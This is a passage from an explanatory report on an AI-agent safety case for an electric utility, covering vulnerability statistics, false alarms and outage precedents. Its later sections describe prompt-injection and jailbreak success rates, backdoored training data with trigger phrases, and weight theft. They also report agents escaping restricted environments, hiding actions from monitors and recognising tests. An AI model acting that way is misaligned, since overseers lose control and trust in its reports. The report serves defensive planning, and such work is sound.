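| Anthropic's open-source scans | 37,966 | 94% of the 6,376 reviewed | 12% of the 5,087 reported | Anthropic |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scans together | Not given | About 135,000 flaws, share not given | About 7% | Anthropic, partly from a survey of partners |
| OpenAI's Linux search | 2,308 | 75% reproduced by agents | 6% of 948, after ten days | OpenAI |

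Patching rates are low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly because there are too few people to do the work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Organisations that repair their own code can move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model. But fixing many flaws does not show that few remain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that a newer model then found 81 more, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity.

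These counts also do not show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had no use for them. The utility would learn more by checking which of the flaws lie on a route to its gateways.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, an American defence research agency, ran a contest in which teams entered automated systems that had to find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so they knew many of the answers in advance. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

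This is better evidence about repairs than the developers' totals because the competitors did not grade their own patches. A patch had to stop the attack, and the program still had to pass tests of its normal functions. Without those tests, a patch that made the program useless by refusing all input would have counted as a success.

Both conditions depend on what the testers included. Suppose the example utility's agent repairs a flaw in the billing server by rejecting meter readings in an unusual format. The known attack fails, and readings from modern meters still get through. But the oldest meters also use that format, and the test didn't include any of them. The utility should replay a month of real readings through the repaired server and compare the resulting bills with the original ones. It should also try variations of the attack, since a patch may block only the version that the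 agent used.

### Catching an intruder

There is less evidence for live defence. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The figures from Glasswing, Daybreak and DARPA's contest cover only the first. Anthropic reports that its model helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this is a single success, with no count of the frauds the model missed or the legitimate payments it flagged.

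Researchers from the defence laboratories of the Five Eyes countries have run controlled tests, called the CAGE Challenges, in which a program defends a simulated network. In the second challenge, held in 2022, the network had 13 machines. The defender could inspect a machine, remove malicious software from it, restore it from a clean copy or set up decoys. It lost one point for each restoration, because restoring a machine interrupts its users, and ten points each time the attacker disrupted the most important server.

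The scoring is the most useful part for a safety case because it penalises a defender that protects the network by constantly interrupting it. The results are weak evidence about the utility's agent because most entrants used small programs trained for this one game, and the attackers followed scripts that the entrants could practise against. A human intruder who noticed the defender restoring machines would change tactics.

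### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the example utility's monitoring tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, and an intruder causes 10 of them. A detector checks every alert and flags 99% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |

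The detector is 99% accurate, but only about 9% of its flags are correct. It flags about 110 alerts a day, and about 100 of them are harmless. This happens because harmless alerts outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, pointed out this problem for intrusion detection in 1999.

If the agent isolated an office laptop for every flag, and an analyst needed an hour to check and reconnect each one, about 100 employees a day would lose an hour's work to false alarms. The false alarms would also weaken the defence, because the utility lets the agent isolate at most five laptops at once and they would often use up that limit. If flags arrive at random throughout the day, the formula that telephone engineers use for busy lines gives a 25% chance that five laptops are already isolated when a new flag arrives. The agent would therefore be unable to isolate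 a quarter of the real threats it detected. Cutting the check to half an hour would reduce this to about 5%.

Mistakes at the gateways would be more dangerous. Suppose 100 of the daily alerts concern gateways and all of them are harmless. The detector would wrongly flag one a day. If the agent could isolate gateways automatically, the control room would lose contact with 20 substations for 15 minutes every day. If staff urgently need any given gateway for 20 hours a year (0.23% of the time), 365 false isolations a year would cut off a gateway at such a moment nearly once a year. The real figure would probably be higher, because storms break data links and set off alarms just when staff most need to switch lines.

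The utility requires the control-room operator to approve each isolation, which prevents this as long as the operator is paying attention. But at one false request a day, the operator would get about 30 a month and could check only two a month by calling a crew.

Catching more intruders would barely improve these figures, because a detector that caught all ten real alerts would still flag about 100 harmless ones. The utility would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. A language-model agent might help by investigating each flag before anyone acts on it. If it dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 95% of the real ones, about nine real and five false flags would remain each day. The utility would need to measure the agent's actual rates, because an agent that reads the same misleading log as the detector may make the same mistake. The safety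 case should state how many false isolations the utility expects each month, because an accuracy percentage alone doesn't give that number.

### Outages caused by security work

Security products and testers have caused outages without any AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers around the world. The software expected 21 inputs, but another part of the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the update with an automated validator, but the validator was also faulty. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres lost service. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand because a computer that crashes at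 startup may not stay on long enough to download a fix.

CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all its customers at once. The example utility should require its agent to patch a few machines first, then wait. If the utility has 600 office computers and a crashed one takes 15 minutes to repair by hand, undoing a bad patch on all of them would take 150 hours of work, compared with 75 minutes if only the first five had received it. To test the safeguard, engineers can give the agent a patch known to crash a spare computer. The agent passes if the rollout stops at the first group without anyone stepping in. The engineers should repeat the test with the validator switched off, because the crash alone should be enough to stop the rollout.

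Scanning has also disrupted industrial equipment. A 2005 guide to testing industrial systems from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. In another case, an "are you there?" message sent to every address on a factory network made a robot arm about three metres long swing round. The same kind of scan at a chip factory froze a controller and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

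The example utility already forbids its agent to probe live substation controllers. The gas case shows that the utility must also test whether a scan of the office network can stray into the control network. Engineers can put a spare controller behind an undocumented link in a test network, let the agent scan the office side, and check that no probe reaches the controller. When the agent scans equipment on the bench, engineers should check that the device still answers and also measure its electrical outputs, because a relay might reply normally to every message while wrongly signalling its breaker to open.

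A patch can also disrupt a machine other than the one patched. In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the business network and restarted it. The computer shared data with the plant's control system, and the restart reset the data on that system. Safety equipment responded to the missing readings as it would to a drop in cooling water, and shut down the reactor for 48 hours. The safety equipment worked as designed, and the update may have been sound.

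The example utility's table of permitted actions lists a day without billing as the worst consequence of patching an office server. Given the Hatch incident, the utility should test that entry before accepting it. It should choose a quiet time, have crews ready, and restart each server that the agent is allowed to patch, while control-room staff watch for missing readings. Any server whose restart affects the control room should move to a stricter row of the table.

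### From the laboratory to the substation

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI security research often assumes offline tests, transparent models and controlled environments, which infrastructure operators do not have. They say the operators' equipment runs continuously, includes sealed components and leaves little time for testing.

The agents in DARPA's contest could read the source code of the programs they repaired, but relay makers seldom publish their code, and the utility may not know which version each relay runs. OpenAI's agents could crash any number of virtual Linux machines, but the utility has no spare substation to crash, and a virtual copy of an old controller may lack the fault that makes the real one freeze.

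Unfamiliar equipment may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested a model on a mock power plant and told it almost nothing. Help Net Security quotes its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, as saying that the model separated the industrial equipment from the office computers by itself. The model then found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage data from protection relays. OpenAI was working with Dragos on safeguards, so the result is not fully independent. It supports the claim that a model can find flaws around industrial equipment, but the model did not have to keep a power plant running.

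The third difficulty, installing the repair, depends little on the model's skill. Anthropic found that a serious flaw in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. If each of the example utility's substations has one planned outage a year and the outages are evenly spread, half the relays that have to wait for an outage will still have the flaw six months after the patch arrives. Freely available models have taken about as long to catch up with the best closed ones.

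Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which supplies equipment to power companies, writes in POWER that operators must develop patches, check them against real workflows and install them faster. He also expects a glut of unsupported software, and recommends firewalls and separated networks to protect systems that can't be patched. For an old relay, the agent's most useful fix may therefore be a new firewall rule. That rule also needs to be tested for disruption, because it may block the control room's commands as well as an intruder's.

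### Tests closer to the plant

The utility can get more relevant evidence by building a partial replica, with a spare gateway and one relay of each model connected to a computer that simulates the power lines and feeds the relays realistic currents. Engineers could then stage an intrusion during a simulated storm, which they could never do on the live network. They would record how long the agent took to contain the intruder and how many minutes the control room could not reach a substation it needed. The replica would still miss anything its builders did not know about, such as a forgotten modem.

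Shadow running on live alerts exposes the agent to more of the real network's quirks. Engineers can compare the agent's recorded commands with the control-room log and count how often the agent would have isolated a gateway that staff used in the next 15 minutes. Ninety days would provide 900,000 alerts, enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions. Real intrusions would be too rare to show how many the agent misses, so the utility would have to hire people to stage some. If they staged 60 and the agent detected them all, the utility could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 5% of intrusions like those.

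Neither method shows what happens after the agent acts. To find out, the utility needs a supervised trial, starting with laptops in one department and an engineer ready to reverse each action. The trial should make the same comparison as the top claim, which is between the agent and engineers using the best tools that can't make changes themselves. The utility could randomly assign half of a set of staged intrusions to the agent and half to engineers with an advisory tool, then compare the time to containment and the working hours lost. Suppose the agent takes one minute and the engineers take 40. The difference reduces the risk of a blackout only if an intruder could use those 39 minutes to get closer to the breakers. The people staging the intrusions can test this by trying to do so.

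A trial like this could justify letting the agent isolate laptops by itself within a few months. Evidence about gateways would build up much more slowly. If the utility has 12 severe storms in a year and the agent's requests cause no trouble in any of them, the chance of trouble in the next one could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Most of the evidence about intrusions during storms will have to come from the replica.

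## Protection against takeover and misuse of the agent

The tests of scope and skill rest on the assumption that the example utility gives the agent its orders. The fifth premise of the utility's safety case is that no intruder, dishonest employee or compromised supplier can use the agent's skill and access for their own ends.

A captured agent would be more useful to an intruder than a captured employee account. A billing clerk's password gives access to the billing system, and an intruder who wants more has to explore by hand, which may set off alarms. The agent can already isolate laptops, disable accounts and patch servers across the office network, and it can break into systems it has no permission to access. It completes about 137 tasks a day, so a few extra would be hard to spot. Its scans don't surprise anyone because scanning machines is part of its job. Its notes would also help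 an intruder, since they list flaws that the utility has not yet repaired.

ASD's ACSC and its partners use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted agent that an intruder manipulates into doing what the intruder could not do directly. The logs record the action under the agent's identity and look legitimate, which delays detection. The one-way link and the key switches would still keep a hijacked agent from reaching the relays, but the intruder would have free access to the office systems.

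There are four main routes to takeover or misuse:

- In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a log, ticket or web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction.
- In a supplier compromise, an attacker tampers with the model, a tool or a source of data before it reaches the utility.
- In customer misuse, somebody with legitimate access to the model uses it for an attack, or carelessly lets another person do so.
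- In model theft, an attacker copies the model and runs it without the developer's controls.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. The agent may later read text sent by anyone who emails the utility. The forged log entries in the hazard analysis gave the agent false information about a gateway, but a planted instruction is more dangerous because it can give the agent a new task. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* links to research in which agents ran malicious code while reviewing the security of other companies' software, a kind of review the utility also wants its agent to do.

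Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, measures how often planted instructions succeed. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks. The tests probably differed, since Sol's two scores do, so comparing Opus 5's 2.0% directly with Astra's 8.5% could mislead a buyer.

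Retrying an attack makes it much more likely to succeed, though less so than if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this formula with Gray Swan's measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

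| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38% after 10; 99% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% after 15 |

The measured figures are lower, probably because the model resists some attacks no matter how often the attacker tries. But an outsider who can write to the utility's logs is not limited to 15 or even 100 attempts. The utility should therefore block the source of any planted instruction it detects and warn its staff.

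Results also depend on where the agent encounters the planted text. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Citing a later system card, VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, using Anthropic's own software. It also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

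None of these results supports the word "no" in the premise, and none covers an agent that reads a utility's logs and repair tickets. The utility needs its own test, in which hired attackers plant harmless instructions in the logs and tickets, such as an order to isolate a spare laptop, and change their approach after each failure. The safety case should report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

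The utility can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful injection. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving separate agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent would read outside text but have no tools. It would fill in a form with the name of a machine, the time and the type of alert. A second agent would act on the form without seeing the original text. A planted instruction could still make the first agent name the wrong laptop, but it could not give the second agent a new task. However, the second agent would not see details that might have exposed a false alarm.

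### Compromised suppliers

In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges through it, and approves payments without triggering an alert. The agencies also warn that attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble genuine ones. Misleading descriptions can make agents more likely to choose these tools, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

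The agencies recommend a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions. As part of its evidence, the utility would compare that list with what the agent actually runs. Engineers should also replace an approved tool with a slightly altered copy and confirm that the system refuses to load it. This test can show that the agent runs the version the utility approved, but the supplier may have shipped that version with malicious code already in it.

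The model is harder to check than a tool, because someone who tampered with its training data might make it behave normally until it read a particular phrase. Thousands of tests would miss the tampering unless one happened to contain the phrase. The utility therefore has to rely on the developer's account of who can alter the model, and on limits that hold however the model behaves.

### Refusals and repeated attempts

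Developers also have to stop their own customers from using the models for attacks. OpenAI's threat model for Astra lists disruption of operational technology among its catastrophic scenarios. One barrier is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, unlike in prompt injection, where an outsider deceives the user's agent.

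OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. The gap may overstate Astra's advantage because the jailbreaks targeted its predecessors, but half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI tested both models without the classifiers that also screen customers' requests.

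A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves an attacker an 8.5% chance of success per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 51% within eight attempts and 90% within 26. Gray Swan's results suggest that real attempts are not independent, so an attacker may need more attempts than this, or fewer if they learn from each failure.

Refusals are more useful if failed attempts have consequences. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and each refusal had a 20% chance of leading the developer to close the account, an attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account would be 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2), or about 32%. With three accounts, it would be 68%. A developer therefore needs to make new accounts hard to obtain as well as refuse bad requests. OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that show signs of misuse, and it applies stricter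 refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. It acknowledges that a user can split an attack into permissible steps across several sessions or accounts.

Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI told them which safeguards had blocked them, information an ordinary attacker would not have. The firms found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. This testing is better evidence about the product than the 91.5% figure, because it covers the whole set of safeguards and lets the attackers adapt.

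A dishonest utility employee may not need a jailbreak, because the agent's normal work includes breaking into systems. The utility should check each request against the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. To test this check, an engineer could sign in as a billing clerk and ask the agent to disable a colleague's account.

### Access tiers and identity checks

OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts, and Daybreak removes many of those filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The programme has two tiers. Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work (OpenAI, *Daybreak Blue*). Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which approved defenders can use for advanced research, exploit validation and security testing (OpenAI, *Daybreak Red*). Red requires separate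 approval, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue.

In OpenAI's tests, even Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks like those red teams carry out. Blue did not remove every limit, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks. Someone who stole the utility's Blue account would still get much of the help that Astra refuses ordinary customers.

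OpenAI checks who the customers of its Daybreak security project are. It may verify an enterprise through an organisation-level process, and its checks on individuals include identity verification and hardware security keys. Customers must have authority over the systems they test, and they must not enable Daybreak for third-party access or customer-facing applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI also uses monitoring and legal declarations.

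Anthropic's Project Glasswing relies more on limiting access to a small group. TensorFeed describes a single, strictly controlled tier of about 12 vetted partners, apparently not counting the 40 or so other organisations Anthropic announced. Anthropic has since opened its most powerful models to more security teams.

These checks establish who applied for access, but not who uses it afterwards. An agent that works overnight cannot touch a hardware key, so it will probably sign in with a digital key stored on a server. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal such keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The utility should give each agent its own key and replace it often. It could then simulate a theft by using a copied key from an unfamiliar computer, and record how long staff take to notice and cancel the key.

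### Theft of the model

Account checks offer no protection if an attacker steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The thief could run the model without a monitor or any risk of a ban, and could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The stolen copy would not have the utility's passwords, but if the utility's agent ran on the same model, the thief could practise prompt injections on the copy without limit and then use only those that worked on the utility's agent.

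The utility cannot prevent theft of the model's weights from the developer, so it has to ask the developer for evidence that they are protected. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, restricts who can reach them, limits outgoing network traffic and monitors for attempts to remove the weights. The system card describes these controls but not how well they have withstood attack. The utility has reason to ask for test results, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in the July incident.

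States are the most obvious suspects, since they have the resources for such a theft and many already attack infrastructure. Yet Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that developers' thresholds for cyber risk focus on how much AI helps unskilled attackers, and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones. The utility's safety case should therefore specify which attackers it covers. If these include states, the case should assume that they can study a model at least as good as the agent's.

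### When safeguards stop the defender

Safeguards against misuse can also interrupt the utility's own work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones and long-running ones that have little to do with security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company runs its own agent through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

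If safeguards wrongly stopped 1% of the utility's tasks, the agent would lose more than one task a day. These losses might cluster during an intrusion, when they would do the most harm, because the commands used to trace an intruder can resemble an attack. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during their incident, and he thinks Blue fixes this problem.

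The utility should run staged intrusions with all the developer's safeguards switched on and count how often the agent stops. Its staff also need a way to carry on without the agent. Switching the safeguards off to prevent these stops would be a poor solution, because the developer's monitor may be the first to detect a takeover of the agent. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some types of request, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation, so the utility should choose a connection that allows the monitor to stop the agent.

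### Who should have access

People who favour tight restrictions argue that every approved customer is another account that attackers could steal. If each customer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its account each year, 40 customers would lose about one account every 25 years, while the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI has approved would lose about two a year. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that without safeguards, these capabilities could make attackers more effective.

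Supporters of wider access reply that restrictions reduce the time defenders have to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but that giving defenders broad access is crucial. This argument is strongest for organisations that can repair their systems quickly.

Small utilities are a harder case because they may face the same attackers as large ones but may have nobody to check an agent's findings or protect its keys. They can benefit from Glasswing without joining it, because they receive the patches its members produce. But those patches will not fix a utility's own mistakes in setting firewall rules or passwords.

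A small utility could instead get help from a security company that already has access. TechRadar reports that OpenAI now lets approved firms build its models into their own products and services for clients. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* suggests that Blue may suit managed service providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. The provider would supply the specialists and protect the account. But if one provider served 50 utilities, an intruder who captured its agent might reach all 50. A small utility should start by letting the provider's agent read exported logs and recommend repairs for the utility's own staff to carry out. This would slow the response to intruders, but a captured agent could not disconnect anything by itself.

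## How much confidence the whole argument deserves

None of the five premises in the example utility's case is certain. The utility's analysts may have missed a hazard, and the agent may have passed its tests knowing that they were tests. The utility has to work out how far these doubts together weaken the top claim.

### Adding up the doubts

Confidence in a safety case is different from the probability of an accident. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days are wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in such a prediction. Similarly, the utility might claim that its agent will cause at most one blackout in 200 years, and then ask how likely the argument for that figure is to be sound.

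The doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose the utility is 95% confident in its figure, but if the argument is wrong, the agent will cause a blackout every two years. The expected number of blackouts a year is

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03,

or about one in 34 years. Most of this comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. In the earlier comparison with attackers, the agent was worth deploying only if it caused fewer than one blackout in 100 years. To meet that standard here, the utility would need to be about 99% confident in its argument.

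The argument works only if all five premises hold. If the utility is 95% certain of each, each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, these chances never overlap and add up to 25%, so confidence in the whole argument is only guaranteed to be at least 75%. If the premises are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could reach 95% only if a single mistake would make all five premises false. To guarantee 99%, the five chances of error must add up to no more than 1%, so the utility must be 99.8% certain of each premise.

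The 3/*n* rule bounds how often the agent leaves its scope, but no such formula shows that a list of hazards is complete. In the earlier example, two teams of analysts working separately probably still missed about four of 50 unsafe actions.

It is easier to reduce the harm if the argument is wrong than to become more confident that it is right. Suppose key switches and a one-way link would limit even an agent that violated every other premise to one blackout in 20 years. The utility would then need about 89% confidence in the whole argument, or 97.8% in each premise. These devices belong to the second premise, so the utility would need more confidence in that premise than in the others. But an engineer can test a key switch by locking it and trying to load new software, whereas no such test can settle how the agent will behave next year.

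### When two barriers fail together

The utility has two main barriers against isolating a gateway at a dangerous moment. The operator can refuse the request, and if the operator approves it by mistake, a timer reconnects the gateway after 15 minutes. If each barrier fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause. For example, faulty gateway software might leave a substation off the operator's list and also stop the timer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause defeats both barriers once in 1,000 times. Each barrier also fails 0.9% of the time from separate causes, and these failures coincide about once in 12,000 times. The total probability that both barriers fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about one in 925, roughly ten times worse than if their failures were independent.

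Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would improve this only to about one in 1,000. Keeping two barriers but halving the share of failures with a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would improve it to about one in 1,700. The utility should therefore spend money on making the barriers different from each other before buying more.

Engineers use records of accidental equipment failures to estimate what fraction of failures the barriers share. Those records don't predict how often both barriers would fail against an intruder, or against an agent that is good at finding flaws, because either could exploit the shared flaw every time. Two barriers may then protect the utility little better than one.

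### What the safeguards have in common

The most obvious shared cause is the model. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three automated layers in OpenAI's monitoring. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents examine the whole record and decide whether to call a person. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

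If the utility's monitor runs on the same model as its agent, a forged log entry that misleads the agent will probably mislead the monitor too. A monitor from another developer would help, although models trained on much of the same text may make some of the same mistakes. A persuasive log entry has no effect on a simple program that counts the machines the agent has isolated, but such a program cannot judge whether each isolation was wise.

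Buying everything from one supplier creates a similar weakness. A faulty update could disable the agent and the monitor at the same time, and a supplier employee with the right access could tamper with both.

Shared causes can also build up slowly. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that as an agent writes more of a company's code, its blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them. If the utility's agent writes both a firewall rule and its test, it may forget the backup radio link in both.

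Finally, the same skill may defeat several barriers. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. An agent skilled enough to escape a restricted environment may therefore also be able to hide its actions from the monitor. The utility's firewall, log server and isolation tool are all software, and they may all contain Brotli.

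A single change can weaken several kinds of evidence at once. If a new version of the agent is better at recognising tests and at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as thezvi notes of GPT-6.2 Astra, then test results and monitoring both become weaker evidence for the utility's third premise.

In September, one kind of barrier caught the failure of another. The isolation around a model in training failed when the model used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point in the records where the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because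 OpenAI built the system after learning what the agents had done.

OpenAI has since added a central stop control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of the command. It runs in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each job having its own working shutdown. The utility could apply the same principle by giving the security team a switch that cuts the agent's network connection, on a circuit the agent cannot reach.

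### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A calculation of confidence covers only the doubts that somebody has thought of. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for further doubts part of writing the case. The people writing the case first build the positive argument and check that each claim follows from the ones below it. Challengers then look for defeaters, such as the password server that the control room shared with the office. Finally, the writers decide whether the risk from the remaining doubts is small enough to accept.

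If a defeater turns out to be wrong, the authors record why. Otherwise, they have to change the system or weaken the claim. The utility changed the system by giving the control room its own password server. If it could not have afforded one, it would have had to withdraw the claim that the control room needs nothing from the office network, and every claim that depends on it.

A large case may attract hundreds of defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues propose deciding which to tackle first by considering how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forgotten modem connects some substation to the outside world. Engineers can inspect five substations a day, so checking all 200 would take 40 days and remove a quarter of a percentage point of doubt per day. If there is also a 2% chance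 that the gateway timer fails after a power cut, a one-day test would remove two percentage points, so the engineers should test the timer first. They still have to look for the modem before deployment, because it would let an intruder or the agent bypass the one-way link.

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the 2024 template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they added up the doubts or multiplied the probabilities. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be 65% to 70% by the same methods. They expect a complete case to be harder, because it has many more components.

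Numerical estimates of confidence in a whole safety case have proved hard to justify. Some parts of the argument depend on judgements about the future, where there is no record of past successes and failures to count. The developer's staff usually make these judgements themselves, and an outsider who cannot see their reasoning cannot reproduce the result. Car and aircraft makers have standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have no equivalent and must decide for themselves when they have checked enough.

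Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to make the estimates more consistent. In that method, experts estimate a probability separately, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They replaced the experts with language models so that anyone could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But a panel of models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they were trained on similar data. The utility would also be relying on the same kind of system that the safety case covers to judge whether the case is sound.

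The seven-component result also depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence. For the claim that the agent cannot send a command to any substation, one argument could rest on the design of the one-way link, and another on a month-long test in which hired experts with every password failed to get a command through. If the utility is 95% confident in each argument and they are independent, its confidence in the claim is 99.75%. If a tenth of the doubts are common to both, for instance because the designers and the testers used a map that omitted the same modem, its confidence falls to about 99.3%.

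Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to put numbers on confidence, because trying improves the case even when the resulting numbers aren't credible. That seems right for the utility, since its engineers can use rough estimates to see that the hazard list needs more work than the timer. But a director who reads "94% confident" on the first page will trust the figure more than is justified.

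### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away signs of danger. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

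Defenders reply that a good case includes a search for its own faults. Barrett and colleagues want challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. This answers much of the complaint about bias, provided the challengers have enough time and access and their pay does not depend on the product's release. The utility has also followed Leveson's advice by building its first premise on STPA. Her point about evidence is harder to answer, because nuclear and oil companies have used safety cases for decades without showing how many accidents they would have had otherwise.

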